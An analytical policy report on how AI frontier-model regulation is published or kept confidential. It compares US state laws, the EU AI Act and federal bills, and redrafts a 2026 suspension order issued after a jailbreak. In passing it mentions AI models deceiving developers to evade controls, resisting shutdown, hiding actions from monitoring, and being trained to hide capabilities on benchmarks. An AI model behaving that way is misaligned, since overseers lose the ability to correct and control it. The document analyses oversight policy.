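| What officials published later | The duties, but not site details or the number of attackers | The whole revised directive; operators' plans stay confidential | The whole rule, including its thresholds |
| Whether officials withdrew the old orders | Most in 2011 and two more requirements in 2019; one was still in force then | Yes, as each new directive replaced the last | The 2025 software letters, yes; for the 2022 letters, BIS published no list of withdrawals |

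BIS wrote the fastest rule, and the only one without prior public comment, and had to rewrite its main threshold within about a year. The NRC took seven years and produced requirements that had been through inspections, mock attacks and two rounds of comment. This doesn't prove that consultation made the difference, because a numerical threshold for chips is much easier to write, and to design around, than defences for dozens of different sites.

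The TSA's directives lapse unless officials renew them, which has forced officials to reopen the text every year but has not produced a permanent rule. At the first renewal, they corrected the July 2021 directive and published it. The NRC's 2002 order had no expiry date, so a forgotten requirement could stay in force.

The published rule differed from the confidential order in all three industries. The NRC added requirements, the TSA relaxed them, and BIS extended them to companies that had never received a letter. A company that had read the confidential order knew its duties at the time but could still have guessed wrong about what the permanent rule would contain.

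Companies that had not seen the orders were worse off. An applicant for a new reactor licence had to work from outdated regulations, and a small chip designer had to work from another company's securities filing. Publication helped these companies more than it helped the established plants and Nvidia, which already knew most of what it revealed.

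## Published AI rules and where they disagree

Much of the published law on AI came before the unpublished federal framework, whereas in nuclear power, pipelines and chip exports, published rules followed confidential orders. When federal officials wrote the framework in the summer of 2026, California's and the EU's rules were in force and New York had settled the text of its law. Illinois enacted a law that July. A developer now has to reconcile the framework with several public laws, which don't fully agree with one another either.

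### California's law and the two that followed

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training after the main run counts towards the total, so a model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in that run could still cross the threshold. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

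A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents that involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Every three months it normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

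The developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident qualifies only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Fable jailbreak that Amazon reported in June would not have qualified, since no one reported that it had hurt anybody. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived their developer in this way.

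New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a major amendment in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, finds that the amendment brought the law closer to California's but left some marked differences. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same trigger as California's SB 53. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A large developer must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting and publication duties by regulation. According to ML Strategies' *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*, New York left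 out California's whistleblower protections, perhaps because it already had a general whistleblower law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline and ownership statement. It also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. The audits and the duty to publish a framework start in 2028.

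All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The public gets an annual summary without company names, first due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies train models this large, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep the companies anonymous.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

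The Act describes these duties only broadly. The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. It covers societal risks that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. Companies that sign must get an outside evaluation of a model unless it is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

CSIS cites data from Epoch AI in May 2026 showing three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model meets even a published threshold. SB 53 requires California officials to consider this problem when they review the law's definitions each year, and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.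 New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed statements.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU therefore has a published power to do roughly what the Commerce Department did by letter in June.

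| | Trigger for the fullest duties | Maximum fine | What stays confidential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblower reports, redacted passages |
| New York | Same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, redacted passages |
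| Illinois | Same | Same as New York | Same as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Detailed reports to the AI Office, whose staff must protect trade secrets |

### Who decides what is safe enough

None of these laws sets a limit on how dangerous a model can be before its developer must hold it back. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York's law requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same subjects. The New York wording may produce longer documents, but the developer still chooses the thresholds.

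Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that can break into a small company's network unaided, while another promises this only for models that can break into a national power grid. Both have published a valid framework, but the second developer can release a model that the first has promised to hold back.

A state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little or write vaguely. The developer can also change its promises. The three laws give it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so on a literal reading it could loosen a limit, release a model and publish the change afterwards. The ban on misleading statements would restrain the developer somewhat. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether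 the limits are sensible.

The EU's Code also lets developers define the levels of risk they consider acceptable. But the duty to reduce risk comes from the Act itself, so the Commission can challenge even a developer that has kept all its own promises.

Legislators had a practical reason to let developers write the frameworks. The leading companies already published such documents voluntarily, and CSIS observes that bills mirroring industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. But that practice was weak. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

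Such a law is highly predictable for a developer, because the developer writes the hardest part of the requirement. The public can learn what "safe enough" means only from each company's framework, and only as far as that framework is specific.

### Trade-secret redactions

All three states also let a developer redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. It doesn't need an official's approval before redacting.

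*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised this approach when the bills were still drafts. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and its secrecy makes it valuable. A developer could lawfully redact the whole of a new safety test it had invented if rivals could copy the test once they knew the basic idea, even if nobody can judge the model's safety without it. A company could also claim secrecy on weak grounds, because the bills included no procedure for contesting a claim.

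The enacted laws didn't fix this, and New York's became weaker in one respect. Hattingh noted that the draft let state officials ask for the unredacted document, but the final text doesn't. In Illinois, the auditor, a private firm that the developer chooses and pays, sees the unredacted material, while the Act entitles the state only to a redacted copy of the audit report. An attorney general could still sue, arguing that an unnecessary redaction breaks the law, but would first need a reason to suspect one.

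Hattingh also warns that these exemptions may be hard to undo. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing pesticide data could amount to taking a company's property if the government had promised to keep the data secret. If states protect AI trade secrets without limit now, developers may claim compensation when a state later narrows that protection. He proposes a public-interest exception and a way for the state to challenge redactions. The exception would make it harder for developers to know which secrets they can keep, but a challenge procedure alone would put little burden on honest companies.

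Even when a framework is heavily redacted, readers can see that something is missing and get some idea why. Readers of the federal framework had no comparable information until the government produced its index of withheld records, which it did only after a lawsuit.

### How a patchwork forms

Anyone who codifies a confidential requirement without reading it has to guess what it contains, and state officials already face a similar problem. All three state laws let them accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if it is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois allows this for its whole Act but also requires equivalent audits. New York requires copies of the federal reports. State officials can't compare a federal document with their own law unless they can read it. Federal officials could show it to them in confidence, but the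 state would be approving a document that the public and some developers couldn't read.

Codification can also leave out some earlier measures, as it did with nuclear security. Under the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, incident reports would go to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says the draft would also set up a voluntary programme for testing models. If Congress passed the bill without addressing the NSA's classified test, a developer could face two voluntary federal testing schemes with different standards.

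Outsiders can't tell whether the framework replaced any earlier arrangements or added to them. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Anthropic made further commitments when Commerce lifted its order.

Even without secrecy, laws differ when legislatures copy different parts of the same public text. New York and Illinois both appear to have cited the wrong section when copying. New York's public-records exemption covers reports on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to make those reports is in section 1422. Illinois exempts whistleblower reports made under Section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A judge would probably apply both exemptions as intended, and legislators can easily correct the errors because anyone can see them.

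Finally, established companies and newcomers can have different duties, as they did in nuclear power. The American AI laws put most duties on established companies. A start-up with no revenue that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not a safety framework. It would not face the main fines if it failed to report, because those apply only to large developers. In the EU, the same start-up would have the full duties.

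### One developer under five sets of requirements

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a model in early 2028, when all the Illinois duties apply. It trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, sells it in all three states and the EU, has signed the EU's Code and takes part in the federal review. This example assumes that the laws haven't changed and the framework is still unpublished.

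| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code | Federal framework | How they fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release: safety framework | Publish | Publish in detail | Publish | Write one and give it to the AI Office | Unknown | Duplication |
| Before release: report on the model | Publish by release day | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Send to the AI Office | Unknown | Duplication; possible conflict over disclosure |
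| Before release: outside checks | Disclose any | Disclose any | Annual audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Government access for up to 30 days | Partial duplication; federal standard unknown |
| Before release: registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of costs | Every year, plus a fee | Notify the Commission | Unknown | Duplication |
| After an incident: usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, to two offices | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Unknown | Duplication |
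| After an incident: imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | Unknown | Duplication |

The reporting deadlines differ, but a developer can meet all of them. Suppose it learns at noon on Monday that a thief has copied its model and used it in an attack that seriously disrupted a power grid and killed someone. The EU's Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so that report is due on Wednesday. Reports are due in New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday, and in California within 15 days. If people are still in danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority by noon on Tuesday. Reporting to everyone on Tuesday morning would meet every deadline, although the developer would have to deal with at least five offices and several definitions of an incident.

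CSIS groups Illinois with the states that give developers 15 days to file, but the enacted text gives them 72 hours. A developer relying on the CSIS summary could file 12 days late, though it can check the deadline in the published Act.

Two requirements conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other, and the most likely conflict is between the federal framework and the state laws. The state laws don't count giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation as a release, so a developer can give it to the NSA without publishing a report. Giving it to a bank or a utility to use probably does count, so the developer would have to publish its report when these trusted partners receive the model, perhaps weeks before the public launch. If the framework's nondisclosure terms forbid the developer to reveal the partner stage, it can't comply with both the framework and the state laws.

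SB 53 addresses part of this problem because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York's law has no such clause, and neither do the main provisions of Illinois's. Both allow redactions for national security or to comply with federal law, which might be enough to avoid a conflict. But the nondisclosure terms of a voluntary scheme may not count as law, and nobody can determine whether they do without reading them.

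Another order like the one in June could create a clearer conflict with the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. A developer under such an order could not give European officials that access without an American licence.

The framework's remaining unknown terms could duplicate the published rules, conflict with them, or do neither. The framework may contain its own duty to report incidents. It may also restrict how much of the government's test results the Illinois auditor can see.

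This uncertainty comes from secrecy, because publishing the framework would answer these questions, although the answers could confirm a conflict. Publication would not change the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines, the Illinois audit or the EU's lower threshold. Those differences come from US federalism and from the EU making its own law, and a developer can plan for them.

An unpublished order can also cost a developer more than a fine under published rules. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and a fine of 3% of this developer's turnover would be $60 million. An unpublished order that stopped all its sales for 18 days would cost it about $99 million in revenue.

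### The dispute over preemption

The Trump administration favours federal preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules with national ones. ML Strategies reports that an executive order in December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national approach and directed the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state laws. But an executive order can't cancel state laws by itself, and Congress has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

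The Great American AI Act is narrower. For three years, it would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how companies offer and use those models. In return, it would create national duties similar to those in state laws. Developers would have to report incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, even if no harm had occurred. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

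The draft would also go further than the states on what counts as safe enough. Large developers would hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would assess whether their measures against catastrophic risk were adequate, not just whether they had followed their own frameworks. NetChoice, an industry group, objects in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that these audits could put trade secrets at risk.

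Supporters of preemption argue that developers sell one model nationwide and shouldn't have to track a growing number of state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois Act as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Three similar laws are manageable, but more are on the way. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and Michigan's would apply to some developers with cheaper models. National security is also mainly the responsibility of the federal government, which has intelligence that the states lack.

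Defenders of the state laws reply that the laws are already mostly harmonised. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share "the same core regulatory template". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, as the journalist Maggie Dougherty (2026) reports, so a large developer can hardly avoid all three.

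Published rules that disagree can be brought closer together, as happened with New York's RAISE Act. An earlier version covered developers according to how much they spent on computing and set its catastrophic-risk threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the state then aligned the law more closely with California's SB 53, which New York's legislators could do because they could read SB 53. CSIS adds that many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners helped draft both the American and European rules.

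The evidence favours defenders of the state laws on the main duties. The case for preemption is stronger on administration, since a developer gains little from filing similar forms with several states. But Congress could reduce that duplication without suspending the state laws if it created a single incident report that every state accepts. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly offers another solution. Under certain conditions, a developer could comply with one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's Code or by making an agreement with a federal agency.

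Some opponents are more concerned about who sets the minimum than about duplication. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Illinois adopted its audit requirement after California and New York had both dropped theirs, and a ban on state laws could have prevented Illinois from doing so.

Preemption could create its own patchwork of rules. The Washington Examiner suggests that the draft wouldn't override the Illinois law, while the Future of Privacy Forum expects it to affect that law and its counterparts in California and New York the most. The second reading seems more plausible, because the three laws specifically regulate companies that develop models. But some of the duties in these laws begin when a developer releases a model, so courts might block part of a law and leave the rest in force.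 After three years, the states could enforce the full laws again.

The draft would also do little to protect developers from another "is informed" letter or from the unpublished terms of the federal review, because both come from the federal government and preemption restricts only the states.

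## Publishing one part of a requirement and withholding another

Congress could limit federal secrecy directly by specifying what officials must publish when they restrict a model. The table lists seven ways, which a government can combine, to keep part of a requirement secret while still letting developers plan.

| Design | What officials publish | What they withhold | Who checks the withheld part | How it can fail |
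| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public trigger, classified test | Which models will face review | Test items and the exact pass mark | Outside assessors with security clearance | Developers stay just below the trigger |
| Public duty, withheld reason | What the company must do | The evidence | A court or committee | The evidence is weak and outsiders can't tell |
| Orders that expire | The end date and any renewal | Whatever the order itself withholds | The official who has to renew it | Renewal becomes routine |
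| Publication after a fixed delay | Everything, eventually | The sensitive details until then | The public, afterwards | The date comes before the repair, or too late to help anyone |
| Redacted orders and anonymised precedents | The reasoning | Names and techniques | Someone who can read both versions | Redactions remove the useful part, or readers guess the name |
| Review by a court or cleared committee | The outcome | The evidence and arguments | Judges or legislators | They hear only the government's side, or hear it too late |
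| Briefing every affected developer | Who is entitled to a briefing | The text | The developers | Someone leaks it, and newcomers miss it |

### A public trigger with a classified test

De Mooy would add a public screening step before the NSA's classified test, similar to the published export thresholds for encryption and chips. Officials might announce, for example, that they will review any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or scores above 60 on a named public hacking benchmark. A developer can check both figures itself. The classified test then determines what happens to any model under review.

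The developer still can't predict the result, but De Mooy would allow only five outcomes. Officials could let the release proceed, attach conditions, limit it to certain customers, delay it for a fixed time to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. They would have to give written reasons each time. Because a company knows the possible outcomes in advance, it can prepare for them, for instance by writing contracts that allow for a limited release.

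The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors to check the test but would leave the final decision to federal agencies, as in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional electricity company could then see whether it qualified, even if the list of partners stayed private.

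The usual objection to a public trigger is that developers will design around it, as Nvidia did with the A800 chip. Adding a screen for hacking ability to the computing threshold makes this much harder, because a developer can avoid review only by releasing a model that scores lower. A developer might still train its model to hide its ability on the public benchmark, so officials would need to be able to test any model they suspect of this, whatever its score.

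Officials also need to be able to change the trigger. The safety bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the 10²⁶ threshold and lets officials raise it by regulation with at least 180 days' notice, but not lower it. If better training methods made a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, neither the bill's requirements nor its emergency powers would apply to that model until Congress amended the law. Letting officials lower the threshold with the same notice would fix this, but it would make long training runs somewhat harder for developers to plan.

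Officials must also have settled on a standard before they can publish part of it and withhold the rest. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, claimed on 26 June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. If that was true, officials had no standard to publish or withhold. Having to publish a trigger would at least force them to choose one.

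### A public duty with a withheld reason

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk is roughly the one in the state laws. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, then a final order based on a written finding.

Either kind of order would give the developer far more information than Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic. It would have to describe the source of the danger with "reasonable particularity", set a timetable for compliance, state the conditions for lifting the order, and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The relevant congressional committees would get a copy within three days.

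The public would get less, because the bill requires Commerce to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. Commerce would have to publish its reasons for lifting a provisional order but could let one expire without publishing anything, so an official who regretted a weak order would have some reason to let it lapse. The bill does require Commerce to lift an order once the danger has passed. It also doesn't forbid the developer to announce an order, but a developer that wants good relations with Commerce may prefer to keep quiet.

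Commerce could redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises similar wording in a proposal OpenAI published in June, which would let developers redact their own safety reports. She finds the categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She suggests filing the full version with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act has a similar safeguard for emergency orders, because Congress would have the full text, but it doesn't appoint anyone to rule on Commerce's redactions.

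A rival bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The developer would then have to notify its users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them. If a model had millions of users, notifying them would be almost the same as making the order public. Homeland Security would report its reasons to Congress but would not have to publish them.

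The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the June jailbreak. It applies only after a system has, outside testing, resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions from monitoring, escaped control, or unintentionally killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. Tricking a model into helping with hacking doesn't clearly fit any of these.

### Expiry dates

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no end date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90. Commerce could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts, and Commerce would have to publish it. This is stricter than the practice with pipeline directives, which the Transportation Security Administration has renewed for years under its emergency powers. But the bill doesn't limit the number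 of renewals, so a final order could last 360 days with three full renewals.

Neither bill requires officials to turn a repeated order into a general rule. A law could, for example, allow two renewals and then require Commerce either to propose a rule for every comparable model or to let the order end. Competitors would then know whether the restriction was likely to apply to them. The law would need an exception for dangers specific to one model.

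One clause in the FRONTIER Act could even discourage general standards. Before making a final finding, Commerce must apply its methods for assessing the danger and write a technical assessment, but only if it has published such methods. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any.

Reviews before release need deadlines too, and the proposals disagree about what should happen when a deadline passes. De Mooy would let the developer release the model unless officials invoke a legal power and explain why. OpenAI's proposal would require testing by CAISI, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. A developer could plan its launch with confidence, but an understaffed CAISI might let a dangerous model through. Anthropic's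 proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, an approach based on aircraft regulation.

### Publication after a fixed delay

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, already follows a published timetable. It normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw, then publishes the details 30 days after the repair. Since 2025 it has also announced, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the 90 days end. Users therefore learn that a problem exists before Project Zero publishes details that attackers could use.

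A government could treat emergency orders the same way, publishing the order immediately and the technical details after, say, 180 days. The main objection is that a difficult weakness in a model's safeguards could take longer than that to fix, and the technique for exploiting it may also work on other companies' models.

Officials could address this by allowing extensions only for specific details, each with a published explanation and a new date, and publishing the rest of the order on time. Extensions are easy to abuse, so De Mooy's proposals for enforcing deadlines are useful. She proposes a public log of extensions, and agencies that fail to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog). If the failures continued, the programme would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

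Some copies of an open-weight model will never receive the repair. For these models, officials could publish a general warning and explain how to protect against the flaw, but withhold working instructions for exploiting it as long as those instructions remain dangerous.

### Anonymised precedents and shared briefings

Competitors need to know how officials decide cases more than whose cases they are. American tax officials issue "private letter rulings", which tell one taxpayer how the law applies to a particular transaction, and publish them with names and other identifying details removed. Other taxpayers can't cite these rulings as precedent, but they can see how officials reason.

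Anonymity works much less well for frontier AI, because there are few developers and because customers notice when a model disappears. Anonymised decisions make more sense for cases that ended without a restriction. Suppose Commerce had published a short note, without naming the model, explaining that it had reviewed a reported jailbreak and taken no action because the model helped only with tasks any competent programmer could already do. Every developer would have learned something about the standard, and readers would have had little chance of identifying the model.

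The small number of companies makes shared briefings easier. Officials could publish which developers are entitled to see a confidential requirement, such as anyone training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and give them all the same text. They should also tell each developer that the others have received it, so that nobody suspects a rival of getting better terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did roughly this in 2002, when it issued confidential security measures to all 104 commercial plants.

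A briefing also gives developers actual notice, which can make an unpublished general rule binding on them. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and some developers would be foreign companies or loose groups of open-source programmers with nobody to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The public would still know nothing, and although the developers could check that officials had treated them equally, they have no particular reason to complain if the requirement is too weak.

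### Review by courts and committees

If the public can't see the evidence, someone else has to judge it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would have 30 days to hold it and decide. Commerce would have to show the developer all the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. That is much more than Anthropic received in June. But the hearing would take place inside Commerce, and if both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40 of a 45-day order.

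A court could review a final order and overturn it as arbitrary, a kind of review Congress has ruled out for export controls. Before a final order, however, courts could hear only constitutional challenges, so a judge would probably never rule on the evidence for an order that lasted no longer than the June one.

The AI Kill Switch Act provides a faster review but gives the developer fewer rights. The developer would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the request would count as refused if the department didn't answer within five days. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill doesn't entitle it to see the evidence. De Mooy wants a different part of government to hear appeals, which neither bill provides for at the first stage.

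These protections do little if officials can avoid them by using another law. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) criticises the June order for lacking due process and relying on powers that were not designed for AI. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for stopping a release. Anthropic asked for much the same in June, in a call quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

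The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists this among the bill's main features. An order issued another way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But Commerce could argue that the risk cited in Lutnick's June letter, use by foreign military intelligence, is a different ground that the bill does not cover. The Center for American Progress's proposal would avoid this problem by applying disclosure and court review to any restriction on a model, whatever power officials use.

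### The June order, redrafted

Suppose a law like the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June 2026, and that it also required Commerce to publish a provisional order on the day the order took effect, brief every developer of a comparable model within a week, and publish the technical details after 180 days. Suppose also that Anthropic repaired its safeguard as quickly as it really did, so Commerce lifted the order on 30 June.

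The public part of the order, dated 12 June, could contain these terms:

- Anthropic must suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by 10 pm Eastern time. Listed organisations that defend critical systems may keep using Mythos 5.
- Commerce is acting because an outside company has demonstrated a way around a safeguard against hacking.
- Commerce will lift the order when CAISI confirms that a new safeguard stops the technique in at least 99% of its test attempts.
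- The order expires on 27 July unless Commerce replaces it with a final one.
- Anthropic can ask for a hearing until 22 June. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones are crimes.

A confidential annex contains the technique and the evidence that it works. Anthropic and the congressional committees receive the annex with the order. CAISI keeps its test attempts secret even from Anthropic, which could otherwise train the safeguard to block only those attempts.

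| | Day 1 (12 June) | Day 30 (11 July) | Day 180 (8 December) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The whole order, the technique, the evidence, and what it must achieve to resume sales | How its new safeguard scored, and Commerce's written reasons for lifting the order | Which details Commerce is publishing and which it still withholds |
| Competitors | The kind of failure that led to the order, and the standard for ending it | The technique, from a confidential briefing, and whether it works on their own models | How Commerce handled similar reports about other models, without names |
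| The public | Which models are suspended, why in general terms, and the latest date the order can end without a new decision | That Anthropic met the published condition | The technique and test results, except for details under a published extension |

The redraft would help most on day 1, because Anthropic couldn't learn from the real letter how to resume sales. Loveless describes the company's deeper objection as procedural, and the redraft would largely resolve it. Competitors would no longer have to guess whether Commerce was reacting to the jailbreak or to Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw Fable.

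Publishing even the general reason would also be risky if the same technique worked on models that other companies were still selling, because attackers could learn from it where to look. Commerce might have to describe the problem only as "a safeguard failure" until it had briefed the other developers. The public would then have only a vague reason for about a week, which seems acceptable.

The 99% condition is easy to plan for but narrow. A safeguard that stops one technique may not stop the next, and Commerce would need new evidence to issue another order. If Anthropic had failed to repair the safeguard, Commerce would have needed a final order by 27 July and a renewal by 25 October. The public would have been able to read both on day 180, and the committees would have seen the evidence behind each.

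The weakest assumption is that Commerce could have issued the order at all. Anthropic said that less capable models on sale could do the same things, so officials might have struggled to show an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The bill disregards information available from other public sources, but not information available from other AI models. The availability of rival models would therefore be a good argument against the order at the hearing, but would not automatically defeat it. This high standard alone would give developers some predictability, because Commerce could not use the power for an ordinary jailbreak.

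### Prospects after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act began as the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote on a combined bill in December. By 18 November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm also expected Representative Ted Lieu to keep pushing his AI Kill Switch Act. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

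The Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, and would add reporting and audit duties. None of the reported changes concerns the publication of emergency orders.

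A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, and that lawmakers have not agreed on a bill's core ideas or on preemption. A law on emergency orders in 2027 is possible, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

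The new majorities may affect secrecy sooner through subpoenas. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand the federal framework and the evidence behind the June order, though the administration could resist in court. Officials could also adopt most of the split designs themselves. Commerce could publish its next letter with the sensitive parts removed, and the White House could publish the framework's timetable while keeping the test classified. But a later official could reverse either decision without telling anyone, which is why most of the reformers want Congress to act.
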